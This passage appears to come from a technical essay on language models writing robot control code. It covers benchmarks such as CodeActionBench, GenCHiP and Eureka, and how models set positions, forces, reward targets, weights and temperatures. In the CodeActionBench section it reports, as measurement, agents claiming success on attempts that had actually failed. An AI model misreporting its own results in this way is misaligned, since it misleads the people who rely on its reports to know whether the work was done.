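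Part of this recovery is correcting numbers. After the bad grasp near the robot's base, the model compared the printed grasp and cube positions, concluded that the grasp was wrong, and wrote a new program that rejected any grasp within 20 cm of the base. For the apple, a person typed "grasped the apple too high" and the next program succeeded. In both cases the evidence came from outside the program, either from a second measurement or from a person watching.

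Fu and colleagues' agent adds a library of functions and a step that merges nine candidate programs into one. With only low-level primitives, it completed 97% of cube lifts, 98% of stacks, 100% of wipes, 89% of restacks and 74% of two-arm lifts, but 20% of handovers and none of the 100 peg insertions. A stricter prompt that told the model to look for bugs and demand evidence of success did not help, as the average success rate was 65%, compared with 68% without it.

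Peg insertion appears to be possible with these primitives, even though the arm cannot yield on command. If the human programs' 88.5% average covers all seven tasks, they must have inserted the peg at least some of the time, because six perfect scores and a zero average only 85.7%. The models had the same functions, so the difference in results came from the strategy or the numbers. Fu and colleagues describe programs as still brittle in tasks such as insertion and pouring, which need continuous feedback while the objects touch.

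### Tools that agents write for themselves

The models working with low-level primitives kept writing similar helper functions, and Fu and colleagues turned these into a library. They gathered the successful S3 programs from all 12 models, extracted the function definitions, and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out those that recurred and did not depend on one task. Seven of the nine resulting functions convert between images, points and rotations or do similar geometry. With these, the model does not have to write a formula it could get wrong, and it has no value to choose.

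The other two functions take a number with a default. `interpolate_segment` places intermediate points along a line, 3 cm apart by default. `select_top_down_grasp` picks the best-scoring grasp among those close enough to vertical. Its default threshold of 0.8 allows the hand to point up to 37 degrees from straight down. Later programs set their own thresholds. One used 0.7, which allows 46 degrees. Another started at 0.8 and relaxed it to 0.5, or 60 degrees, if no grasp passed. The geometry is fixed in advance, and the model decides at run time how strict to be with the available grasps.

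Fu and colleagues say that an agent could keep adding to the library as it collects more successes, but they built the library in a single pass. Their results therefore cover reusing tools, but not improving them over many rounds.

A tool helps only if the model uses what it returns. Before further training, the Qwen model placed one cube on another by adding a fixed 5 cm to the lower cube's position. Fu and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, with success in the simulator as the reward. After that, its program got the sizes of both cubes from the perception function and added half the height of each. This also gives 5 cm for two 5 cm cubes, but it works for a 3 cm cube or a tennis ball too. Stacking success rose from 4% to 44% in simulation, and from 3 of 25 attempts to 19 of 25 on a real arm. The old program had also failed to pick up the cube, so it is unclear how much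 of the improvement came from computing the height.

Even with the same division of labour, a model may assume a number instead of measuring it. With the library available for both, Gemini 3 Pro wrote one program that measured the top and bottom of each object with the depth camera, and another that set the cube's height to 0.05, with the explanation that this was usual for such cubes.

### When the model has to find the positions itself

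In all the programs above, the camera functions supplied positions, or at least the depth of every pixel. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent colour images, the cameras' calibration and readings from the grippers, but no depth images, object positions or grasp planner. Its 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot include stacking bowls, hanging up a mug, pouring balls from one bin into another and opening a microwave.

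The agent moves the robot by giving a target position for the fingertips in metres, an optional orientation and a gripper opening between 0 and 1. It cannot set a force or a stiffness. A motion planner rejects any target it cannot find a path to. The planner checks for collisions between parts of the robot but ignores the table and the objects, so it can accept a target below the table top. The controller stops a movement that stalls, and each task has a limit on tool calls and on simulated time.

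The agent therefore has to work out each position from pixels. One way is triangulation, where the agent moves a camera a known distance and marks the same point in the images taken before and after. For a sideways move of $b$ metres, the distance to the point is

$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $d$ is how far the point shifted in the image. With a focal length of 300 pixels and a move of 5 cm, a point 30 cm away shifts by 50 pixels. If the agent marks it one pixel off and gets 49, the formula gives 30.6 cm. A single pixel has become an error of 6 mm, which is enough to miss a narrow hole. This is a failure of perception that reaches the robot as a wrong number, so the two categories overlap.

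The agent can also measure a surface's position directly by moving the gripper forward in small steps until it touches something. Or it can guess an object's size and compare that with its size in the image to estimate the distance, which is then only as accurate as the guess.

The instructions do not specify how precise the result has to be. "Open the microwave door wide" means opening it to at least 60% of its range, and a laptop counts as open at 40%. A scanner is "close" to an object when it is less than 7 cm away. The agent has to choose a number for each word, as a model does when it decides how far "a bit to the right" is, and it gets no feedback from the scoring program on whether its number was good enough.

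Lyu and colleagues tested nine systems, each a model together with the software that manages its conversation and tool calls, and gave each three attempts per task. Of the 675 attempts, 184 (27%) succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, did best with 73.3% and solved 22 tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5 reached 49.3% with the benchmark's own software and 45.3% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 20.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worst with 2.7%. Astra ran only in Codex CLI, so its lead may not be due to the model alone.

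For each failed attempt, Lyu and colleagues looked for the earliest stage at which something had gone wrong.

| System | Successful attempts | Never confirmed at the right place | Reached it, but lost the object or missed the required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 55 of 75 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 (benchmark's software) | 37 of 75 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 34 of 75 | 17 | 22 |
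| Other six systems | 58 of 450 | 242 | 142 |

The remaining 12 failures either missed only a final condition on the gripper or could not be assigned to a stage. In some attempts in the last column, the robot touched the object without a confirmed arrival. Most failures of the six weaker systems came before the gripper was confirmed to be in position, while most failures of the three stronger systems came later, while holding, placing or releasing the object.

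These are stages of failure, not causes. A gripper may fail to reach the right place because the agent marked the wrong pixel, chose the wrong object or never tried to go there. Lyu and colleagues note that their checks do not measure grip force or identify whether perception or contact caused the failure.

Other counts relate more directly to the numbers in the code. Of about 18,400 robot actions, 22% did not complete. The planner refused half of these, and most of the others stalled, as happens when a target lies inside something solid. Only about 4% of the submitted programs ended in a Python error or broke the rules of the code environment, so far more bad targets ran without a Python error than caused one.

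To check that the tasks were possible, Lyu and colleagues also wrote a solution to each with full knowledge of the scene. All 25 solutions worked through the same interface and within the same limits. Poses and gripper openings are therefore enough for these tasks, without force control. The agents lacked the right poses or a plan for using them.

The systems measured object positions in different ways. Astra triangulated in all 75 attempts and probed by touch in only 6. With the benchmark's software, Claude Opus 5 probed by touch in 71 attempts and triangulated in 10. In Claude Code, it probed by touch in 67 and triangulated in 24. Touching an object can move it, making the measured position out of date. However, the comparison can't show that triangulation made Astra better, because the systems differ in many other ways.

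An agent that can't see the scoring thresholds also has to decide when it has finished. Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. In some of these, the agent may have judged the object close enough to the goal when the benchmark required it to be closer.

### Why a soft arm tolerates a position error

Better cameras and better triangulation reduce position errors, and a compliant arm reduces the effect of the errors that remain. When a surface stops the arm short of its target, the arm presses on it with a force equal to its stiffness times the remaining distance, $F = k\,\Delta x$. If the camera misjudges the height of the surface by $e$, the force changes by $k\,e$, so with a low stiffness even a large error changes the force only slightly.

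In the peg and plate example, the compliant program aims 2 cm past the point of contact at 100 N/m, so it presses with 2 N if the estimated plate height is right and between 1.6 N and 2.4 N if the estimate is off by up to 4 mm. An arm with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m behaves almost like a rigid arm. If it aims exactly at the surface and the target is 4 mm too low, it presses with 200 N. If the target is 4 mm too high, the peg stops above the plate. Aiming 2 cm too deep to ensure contact would call for 1,000 N, and the robot would probably shut down or break something first.

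Sideways errors work the same way. Suppose the peg's tip is in the hole, but the target lies 2 mm to one side. An arm with a sideways stiffness of 600 N/m pushes the peg against the wall with 1.2 N, which creates about 0.4 N of friction. The 2 N downward push can overcome that. At 50,000 N/m, the arm pushes against the wall with 100 N and creates 30 N of friction, so the peg is likely to jam.

A softer arm is less accurate. As the peg slides in and nears its target depth, the downward push weakens. At 100 N/m, the push falls to 0.4 N when the peg is still about 4 mm short, and the peg stops there. If the peg misses the hole, a softer arm only lets it rest on the plate without damage, and the code still needs a search pattern, such as the loop above, to find the opening.

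### GenCHiP: letting the model set stiffness and force

Neither benchmark gave the model a stiffness to choose. Burns, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *GenCHiP*, did so with GPT-4, in a version from June 2023. Their starting point was that earlier systems, such as Code as Policies, described a task as a list of target poses, so that each step was

$$t_i = x_{target,i}.$$

In GenCHiP, a step also has a stiffness for each direction of motion,

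$$t_i = (x_{target,i},\ \sigma_i),$$

and the model may add a condition that ends the movement, such as an upward force above some value or a position beyond some line. An instruction like "move down until something pushes back" then becomes one function call. In one example, the robot moves a cable back and forth until it no longer feels an upward force, which means that the cable has reached an opening.

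The model sets only the stiffness values $\sigma_i$, and the controller computes the damping and inertia from these and the robot's properties. The model therefore can't cause the ringing that follows when a program raises the stiffness without changing the damping.

The arm was a Universal Robots UR5e, which accepts positions and not forces. To make it act like a spring, the controller reads a force sensor at the wrist and keeps adjusting the motion according to

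$$M\ddot{x} = (f_d - f_s) - D(\dot{x} - \dot{x}_{ref}) - K(x - x_{ref}),$$

where $f_d$ is the desired force, $f_s$ the force the sensor reads, and the other symbols are those of the mass-spring-damper law used for the cup. If the peg presses too hard, the term $f_d - f_s$ moves the hand back.

The prompt described the task, including the shape of the peg and the objects available. It documented each function and gave the expected range of values for each numeric argument. Its hints included rules, such as not using `while` loops, and phrases, such as "perform a pattern search", that steered the model towards motions suited to imprecise positions. For some tasks, Burns and colleagues added three short examples that moved the arm down until contact, up until a snag, and right until a snag. The ranges narrow the model's guesses, and the examples supply force values that it can copy.

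The first group of tasks was to insert pegs with a round, star-shaped or half-pipe cross-section. A script held each peg over its hole, but the star started at a random rotation of up to 90 degrees, and the half-pipe started either correctly oriented or turned by 180 degrees. The prompt for these pegs included no examples. The second group, which was closer to factory work, involved threading a cable through a plastic channel, taking it out again, and plugging in a waterproof connector. The cable's tension and its angle in the gripper varied in these tasks. In one version of the connector task, a vision system estimated the positions of the plug and socket with an error of up to 4 mm.

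The table shows the success rates over ten trials per task for three kinds of control.

| Task | Poses only | Compliant, with fixed values | Compliant, with values set by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round peg | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Star peg | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Half-pipe peg | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Remove cable | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Thread cable | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Connector, known positions | 0% | 20% | 90% |
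| Connector, estimated positions | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Burns and colleagues report gains over interfaces without compliance of more than three times on the pegs and more than four times on the industrial tasks. The averages in the table are 77% against 23% for the pegs (3.3 times) and 85% against 10% for the industrial tasks (8.5 times).

The middle column separates the gain from using a compliant arm from the gain from letting the model choose the numbers. On the pegs, a compliant arm with fixed values already averaged 67%. Letting the model set the values added one success in ten for the star and two in ten for the half-pipe, which could be chance. On the industrial tasks, fixed values averaged 33% and the model's values 85%. A single setting worked well enough for pushing different pegs into holes, but threading a cable and seating a connector needed values suited to the task.

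The reported results are better than GPT-4 would typically achieve on its own, because Burns and colleagues asked it for five programs per task, reported the best one, and tuned a reference position for each task by hand. A person therefore chose at least one number that mattered. To compare the interfaces, they took the best program written for the compliant arm and swapped in the other control functions. This isolates the effect of the controller, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 would have written if it had known it could only send poses.

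The half-pipe result also depended on starting rotation rather than force. The program searched in only one direction, so all five successes were in one starting rotation and all five failures in the other. An expert's scripted search, tuned on the round peg, did worse, succeeding in 100% of trials on the round peg, 10% on the star and 0% on the half-pipe. The model did better there because its search pattern suited the shape. For example, it turned the star through multiples of 45 degrees.

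Without the three examples, GPT-4 mostly failed at the industrial tasks. It still removed the cable in 60% of trials, but it never threaded the cable or seated the connector. Burns and colleagues say this was because the model tended to write `while` loops that did not fit the interface, and because the programs worked only within a narrow range of forces that was hard to infer from the documentation alone.

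They then sorted failed cable-removal programs, 15 from each of three levels of hints, by how much work a person would need to repair them. Some programs used undefined variables. A rule in the prompt made this error less common, and writing pseudocode first reduced it further. Other programs ran but pulled the cable upwards without wiggling it, and those needed new waypoints as well as new forces. Once the prompt included all the hints, the most common remaining error was a wrong force value.

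## Reward targets when designers fix the weights

In the GenCHiP experiments, the arm used the force values GPT-4 wrote, so a value outside a narrow range made the program fail. With a reward function, the model instead specifies a result, such as a torso height of 0.65 m, and an optimiser works out the joint movements that produce it. Yu and colleagues designed their 2023 system, Language to Rewards, around this division of work. They argued that people usually describe outcomes ("stand up") rather than motor commands (15 newton metres at the hip), so rewards should be easier for a language model to write than low-level actions.

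### From an instruction to a reward

The system calls GPT-4 twice for each instruction. In the first call, GPT-4 fills in a form that describes the motion in ordinary language. The form for a four-legged robot has blanks for the torso's roll, pitch and height, the robot's heading or turning speed, and its location or walking speed. The default is 0.3 m for the height and 0 for the other numeric blanks. Optional lines describe the feet, such as how high to lift one.

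In the second call, GPT-4 turns the completed form into code that calls a few functions Yu and colleagues wrote. For "make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human", the code might look like this illustration, which leaves out the code for the feet.

```python
reset_reward()
set_torso_targets(0.65,            # torso height (m)
                  np.deg2rad(90),  # pitch: nose straight up
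                  0.0,             # roll
                  (0.0, 0.0),      # location to stay at (m)
                  None,            # no walking-speed target
                  0.0,             # heading: east
                  None)            # no turning-speed target
execute_plan(4)                    # run for 4 seconds
```

(The form uses degrees and the functions use radians, hence the conversion.) These calls set the target values in a reward function that already exists. MuJoCo MPC, a model predictive controller that plans with a physics simulator, then looks for the movements that maximise it:

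$$R(s,a) = -\sum_{i} w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual, the difference between the robot's behavior and the target for term $i$, and $\psi_i$ is the target value. For torso height $h$, the residual is $h - \psi$. The function $n_i$ turns the residual into a penalty that is zero when the residual is zero, and $w_i$ is the weight. The highest possible reward is therefore zero, which the robot gets by meeting every target.

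In the appendix, $n_i$ is the square of the gap. A squared penalty gets steeper further from the target, whereas the exponential term in the cup example flattens out.

### What the prompt supplies and what it leaves open

The prompt for the first call gives the torso's height as about 0.3 m when the robot stands on four feet and about 0.65 m when it stands upright on two. To make the robot stand up, GPT-4 can copy the target height from the prompt and infer the target pitch from the word "upright".

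Other instructions leave the target value more open. "Spin fast" needs a turning speed, but the default is 0 degrees per second and the prompt has no figure for "fast". Yu and colleagues describe the expected behaviour only as reaching a fast turning speed. "Sit down low to ground" needs some height below 0.3 m. GPT-4 is instructed to "just use your best judgement" when it is unsure of a value, and to make a best guess rather than a calculation in the second call. Another rule has GPT-4 assume that the robot can do anything, so nothing discourages it from setting an impossible target.

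The language model has to choose fewer numbers for the second robot, an arm with a 20-joint hand. To put an apple in a bowl, the code names the palm, the apple and the bowl, and the reward function drives the distances between them to zero. The target for a drawer is 1 for open or 0 for closed. When the user says "lift the apple to 0.5 m", the instruction already gives the target height.

### Who sets the weights

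The main text of Yu and colleagues' paper describes GPT-4 as adjusting both the targets and the weights. According to the appendix, however, they chose the weights themselves so that the terms would have about the same magnitude, while GPT-4 sets the targets and can switch a term off by giving it a weight of zero. The functions in the prompt fit the appendix, since none takes a weight as an argument and passing `None` for a foot's height disables that term.

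Under the first description, GPT-4 could decide that height matters ten times as much as pitch, but under the second it can only decide whether height counts at all. The 2023 results are therefore evidence that GPT-4 can choose targets, but little evidence about whether it can balance a reward function.

Standing up is a good test of whether one set of weights suits every task. The robot starts on four feet with a level torso.

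| Term | Start | Target | Gap | Weight | Cost (weight × gap²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.30 m | 0.65 m | 0.35 m | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Torso pitch | 0° | 90° | 1.57 rad | 0.6 | 1.48 |

Pitch accounts for 92% of the cost, although its weight is lower. Squaring increases the imbalance, since without it the pitch term would be 0.94 and the other term 0.35. The two terms would be equal if the task called for a pitch of 26 degrees, so they are "about the same magnitude" for a moderate tilt but not for a vertical torso.

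With these numbers, tipping the torso up reduces the cost much more than raising it. Sitting up on folded hind legs, with the torso vertical and its centre still at 0.3 m, removes 92% of the cost. Straightening the legs removes the remaining 0.12, but a wobble of 26 degrees on the way up adds just as much. Near the goal, being 10 cm too low adds the same cost as leaning 7 degrees. A good optimiser should still raise the robot fully, because any shortfall in height adds cost, but height suffers first when balance is difficult.

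Equalising the two costs would require raising the height weight to about 12, which GPT-4 can't do. It could get a similar effect by setting a false target. At a height of 0.3 m, a target of 1.0 m doubles the pull of the height term. The term also keeps pulling at 0.65 m, where the true target would have no effect.

Designers of later controllers have tended to use different weights for different tasks. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists different cost weights for each experiment with a four-legged robot. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) also uses separate weights for trotting, galloping and standing. After the researchers adjusted these weights, a real robot braked stably from a sprint.

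### Results against joint angles and hand positions

Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten programs, and each program ran 50 times in simulation. The system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in the style of Code as Policies, in which GPT-4 called control primitives instead of setting reward targets. The system's success rate was higher than the baseline's on 11 tasks and similar on the other six.

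The percentages appear to be based on the best program each system wrote for a task. They show how many tasks each system could do with its best program, so a user who runs only the first program should expect a lower success rate. Some of the scoring was also lenient about numbers. For example, lifting an object "to 0.5 m" counted as a success if the object stayed above 0.4 m for a second.

The baseline could make the four-legged robot turn towards a heading, walk at given speeds, or set the joint angles of each leg. Yu and colleagues print three of the baseline's answers to the instruction to stand on two feet, which the robot could only do by setting joint angles. The table gives the final hip and knee angles in radians. The angle of the third joint, which swings the leg sideways, was 0 throughout.

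| Answer | Front legs (hip, knee) | Back legs (hip, knee) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.2, 0.5 |
| 3 | Left 0.3, 0.5; right 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.5 |

The back knees range from fully folded to bent at roughly a right angle. By the prompt's description of the joints, a straight hind leg under a vertical torso would have a hip angle near 0 and a knee angle near 3.14, and none of the answers is close to that. Answer 1 uses the prompt's values for standing on all fours for the front legs. The 1.2 in the other two answers matches none of the prompt's examples, so GPT-4 probably guessed it. Even a correct pose might not have been enough, since the robot also has to keep its balance on the way up.

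With a reward function, GPT-4 sets a target height and pitch instead of these twelve joint angles. The controller finds angles that produce that height and pitch, and keeps adjusting the angles as the robot sways.

### Speed penalties for the real robot

None of the hand's targets covers speed, so in simulation the controller handled objects with fast, acrobatic movements that real machines could not perform. Before moving to a real arm with a gripper, Yu and colleagues added a penalty, which the reward code switches on with one function call.

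The penalty adds three times the gripper's speed when that speed exceeds 0.3 (presumably metres per second), and the joints' speed when that exceeds 0.7 (presumably radians per second). Smaller terms discourage fast object motion and differences in speed between the object and the gripper, and encourage keeping the gripper open until it is near the object. As printed, the gripper-speed term jumps from zero to 0.9 as soon as the speed passes 0.3, so it works much like a speed limit, although a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh it.

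People chose every number in this penalty. The arm pushed and grasped objects in the real world using it, but Yu and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no success rate.

### Which errors the optimiser absorbs

An optimiser can compensate for imprecision in only some numbers. GPT-4 doesn't need to specify joint angles, timing or forces, because the controller computes them. A target beyond the robot's reach can also be harmless. If GPT-4 sets a target height of 0.8 m when the robot can only reach 0.65 m, the robot stretches as far as it can, which is the pose the user wanted.

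If the robot can reach a wrong target, it will go there. Suppose GPT-4 sets the target pitch to 60 degrees instead of 90 but gets the height target right. If the torso swings up around the hind feet like a rod, its height is $0.65\sin\theta$ at pitch $\theta$, and the cost is lowest at about 62 degrees (ignoring balance). The correct height target therefore brings the pitch only 2 degrees closer to 90. If GPT-4 sets a turning speed that is too slow for "fast", nothing counteracts the error, so the robot turns slowly.

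A missing target can be worse than a wrong one. When Yu and colleagues skipped the first call and had GPT-4 write the reward code directly, the code often rewarded opening the drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. A controller that plans only a short way ahead then finds no gain in reward until the hand touches the handle, so it may never start. With both calls, the optimiser succeeded nearly every time on most tasks once it had the right reward. Results varied more from run to run on others, such as standing on two feet and setting a banana upright.

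Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, measured the errors in the targets themselves. They trained a four-legged robot to follow any setting of five numbers: a walking speed, a pitch, and a value for each of three gaits. An expert chose the correct setting for "happy", "sad", "scared", "angry" and "excited". GPT-4's settings had a mean squared error of 0.821. When GPT-4 instead proposed several candidates and the system learned from a ranking of them, the error fell to 0.223. (The expert's setting determined the ranking in this test, so the rankings were more consistent than a person's would be.)

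The error adds up speeds, angles and gait values, so 0.821 has no simple physical meaning. But the comparison shows that training a robot to follow its targets does not correct them. Explaining the problem in words did not help much either. In a study with five users, GPT-4's first attempts scored 3.9 out of 7 and its attempts after spoken or written feedback scored 4.2, while ranking four candidates led to a score of 5.5.

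A robot can also meet all its targets in an unwanted way. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, trained simulated robots to walk at up to 1.9 m/s and tested them at 0.3 to 2.1 m/s. With a specification from GPT-5.5 that did not mention gait, the robot kept to every commanded speed in all its runs, but at 0.3 m/s it still used a bounding gait suited to running, with its legs moving rapidly and its body bouncing.

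### The same split in newer systems

Atasever and colleagues let the model choose even fewer numbers than Yu and colleagues did. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 wrote only the form of each requirement, such as "torso height stays above $z_{min}$". The values came from 50 recorded runs by expert controllers in each speed range, and a filter discarded any requirement that these controllers violated more than half the time.

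When the specification prescribed gaits, Qwen's version matched every target speed but used the wrong gait at 1.3 m/s and below, and GPT-5.5's version missed the target speed at 1.9 m/s and above. Reward code that GPT-5.5 wrote directly, including the numbers, made the robot use less energy at most speeds but fall at 1.9 m/s and above. A human-written specification produced no failures at any speed. Fitting the numbers therefore did not make up for weaknesses in the requirements the models chose.

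In *CoTAMP* (Kim and Hwangbo, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol plans how two four-legged robots can help each other over obstacles, such as a ledge that one robot can climb only from the other's back. The model writes a few key poses, and software fills in the movement between them and sends failures back to the model for correction. A final optimiser adjusts the whole motion to obey the laws of physics, and it found a solution in all 30 trials.

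When the model wrote the entire motion in one call, 23 of 30 attempts passed a slightly looser geometric check, but the optimiser could turn only 10 of those into physically possible movements. Many of the others contained implausible jumps. The optimiser starts from the model's motion and can adjust forces and timing, but it keeps the sequence of footholds even when that sequence is bad.

In other systems, the designers fix the targets and the model chooses the weights. In *SUN* (2026), the prompt forbids any change to targets, distances or reward terms. The software divides the weights by their sum, so weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as weights of 2 and 4.

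Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, let a model adjust a self-driving car's style when a passenger says something like "I am feeling dizzy". The model gives each of six cost terms a whole number $\lambda_i$ from 1 to 10, and the software computes the real weight as

$$\omega_i = \hat\omega_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda},$$

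where $\hat\omega_i$ is an expert's normal value for that weight and $\bar\lambda$ is the average of the six numbers. The most extreme choice, a single 10 among 1s, makes that weight four times its normal value. (The printed prompt also permits 0, which would switch a term off.) The model cannot touch the large penalty for a likely collision, and the passenger has to approve a plain-language description of the change before the car applies it. The model also picks the reference speed, so one target value remains in its hands.

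Limits on how far a model can change a weight need as much care with scale as the weights do. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a Qwen model to edit the weights and speed limits of a controller for a tracked rescue robot. The software clips each new value to an allowed range, limits its change from the old value to 0.18, and then applies 80% of that change, so one update can move a parameter by at most 0.144. That is about 1% of the pitch weight's starting value of 15, but 144 times the forward-speed penalty's starting value of 0.001, unless the allowed range prevents so large a change. The paper does not mention rescaling the parameters first, and the model may also edit the 0.18 limit.

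## Weights and temperatures in model-written reward functions

A model that writes a whole reward function chooses its terms, the formula that turns each measurement into a score, and each term's weight and temperature. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a short task description and the part of a simulator's source code that defines the robot's variables, but no ready-made terms or example rewards. In one version of that code, comments list a simulated humanoid's variables and their units but give every range as minus infinity to infinity. GPT-4 could see that the torso's height was in metres, but it had to guess which heights and speeds would come up in training.

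### Why the overall scale matters

As in the cup example, multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best motion unchanged, because the total reward for every possible motion is multiplied by the same factor. Adding a constant $b$ to the reward at every step can change the best motion if attempts differ in length, because it adds $bH$ to the total over $H$ steps. For example, if an attempt ends when the robot drops an object, a positive $b$ favours holding on for longer and a negative $b$ favours dropping it early.

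The scale of the reward also matters in practice, because learning algorithms contain other numbers that do not grow with it. PPO, the algorithm in Ma and colleagues' experiments, usually trains a second network to predict future reward and adds a small bonus for trying varied actions. If rewards are 100 times larger, the second network's squared errors are 10,000 times larger at first, and the bonus becomes negligible. If rewards are 100 times smaller, the bonus can outweigh the task reward and keep the robot moving almost at random. Many versions of PPO rescale rewards or related quantities to reduce these effects. Ma and colleagues kept settings that suited the human-written rewards, and suspected that this was why training on GPT-4's rewards progressed less smoothly.

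*AWLS* (2026) measured a similar effect in a method that trains policies for a simulated robot hand. The method weights each training example by $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ estimates how much better an action was than usual and $\beta$ is a fixed number. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies $A$ by ten, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$ tenfold. When the software first rescaled $A$ to lie between 0 and 1, average success stayed between about 58% and 62% for $\beta$ from 1 to 10. With the raw $A$, success was lower at every setting and fell from about 48% at $\beta = 3$ to 37% at $\beta = 10$.

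A language model did not write the rewards in that test, but model-written rewards vary widely in size. Among the functions Ma and colleagues print, one can never exceed 1 per step, and another, which includes the exponential of a humanoid's running speed, passes 200.

### How far a distance term reaches

Model-written rewards often use the term $\exp(-Td)$, where $d$ is the distance to a goal and $T$ is the temperature. With $T = 10$, the term equals 0.61 at 0.05 m and 0.007 at 0.5 m. A robot half a metre away gets almost no reward from this term and, worse for learning, almost no extra reward for moving a little closer. The table shows the extra reward for moving 1 cm towards the goal.

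| Temperature (per metre) | Reward at 0.05 m | Reward at 0.5 m | Gain from 1 cm at 0.05 m | Gain from 1 cm at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.0074 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.064 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0.081 | 0.00001 |

The best temperature for a given distance follows from the slope. At distance $d$, the term rises towards the goal at a rate of

$$g(T) = T e^{-Td}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dT} = (1 - Td)\,e^{-Td}.$$

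At distance $d$, the reward term $e^{-Td}$ gets steeper as $T$ rises to $1/d$, then flattens as $T$ rises further. The best temperature is therefore $T = 2$ for a robot that starts 0.5 m away and $T = 20$ for one that has to close the last 5 cm. At the best temperature the term equals $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, so if it is far below 0.37 at the robot's starting distance, the temperature is too high.

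A larger weight is a poor substitute for a lower temperature. To match the slope of a term with $T = 2$ at 0.5 m, a term with $T = 10$ needs a weight of 11, which makes it 37 times as steep as the $T = 2$ term at 5 cm. Two terms with different temperatures cover both ranges but add more constants. GPT-4 took another approach in a reward for opening a cabinet, scoring the distance from hand to handle as $1/(1 + 20d)$. At 0.5 m, that formula is about 180 times as steep as $\exp(-20d)$.

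A temperature also has a unit, which the code rarely states. In the example above, $T = 10$ means 10 per metre. If $d$ arrives in millimetres, a gap of 5 cm becomes 50, and the term becomes $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. Training software normally uses 32-bit numbers, which can't represent anything that small, so the term is exactly zero beyond about 1 cm. Even 1 mm from the goal, it is only 0.00005. The program runs without an error, and the robot learns from any other terms in the function. The equivalent temperature for millimetres is 0.01. If 0.01 is used with metres, the term is 0.995 at half a metre and 1 at the goal, so the robot earns nearly the full reward without moving.

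Some programs divide by the temperature instead of multiplying by it, and GPT-4 used both forms in the rewards that Ma and colleagues print. With $\exp(-d/T)$, a temperature of 10 gives 0.95 at a distance of half a metre, so a constant copied from one form into the other can make the term nearly flat.

### A penalty that shrinks as the speed rises

A reasonable temperature does not help if the formula around it has the wrong shape. Ma and colleagues illustrate their method with a reward function for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, and mark GPT-4's later revisions on the code. One revision adds a penalty on the object's spinning speed, `w`. In simplified form, the revised function is:

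```python
if w > 0.5:                                # THRESHOLD
    spin_penalty = exp(-5.0 * (w - 0.5))   # TEMPERATURE
else:
    spin_penalty = 0
total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * spin_penalty   # WEIGHTS
```

The exponential shrinks as `w` grows, so the term penalizes a fast spin less than a slow one, even though each constant looks reasonable. The threshold of 0.5 (presumably radians per second) allows slow turning, 5 is an ordinary temperature, and the weight of 0.2 keeps the penalty below the main terms. The last column of the table shows a formula that behaves as the name suggests.

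| Speed `w` | Penalty as printed | $1 - \exp(-5(w - 0.5))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

The printed penalty jumps from 0 to almost 1 just above the threshold, then shrinks as the speed increases. The robot can avoid it by turning the object very slowly or by spinning it fast, and above 0.5 every increase in speed raises the total reward. GPT-4 probably reused the pattern $\exp(-Tx)$ from the rotation term in the same function, where a smaller $x$ should earn more.

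Adjusting the constants does not fix this. Raising the temperature from 5 to 50 confines the penalty to speeds between 0.5 and about 0.6, even though the higher value looks stricter. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 2 increases what the robot gains by speeding up past the penalty. A reviewer who judged each number separately would probably approve all of them, but would see the mistake immediately after calculating the penalty at two speeds.

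The distance term seems to have had a similar fault at first. As marked, the earlier version added the distance between the nearest fingertip and the object to the reward, so keeping the fingers away increased the reward. GPT-4 later corrected this by changing the term's formula.

The same penalty appears in another reward for this kind of task, with a threshold of 5, a temperature of 10 and a weight of 1. There it has a noticeable effect only at speeds between 5 and about 5.5. GPT-4 described it as a penalty for large angular velocities. After GPT-4 added it, the score, which counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row, rose from 9.29 to 10.43. This is weak evidence that the penalty helped, because Ma and colleagues trained each candidate function once and kept the best of 16, so the rise could be due to chance.

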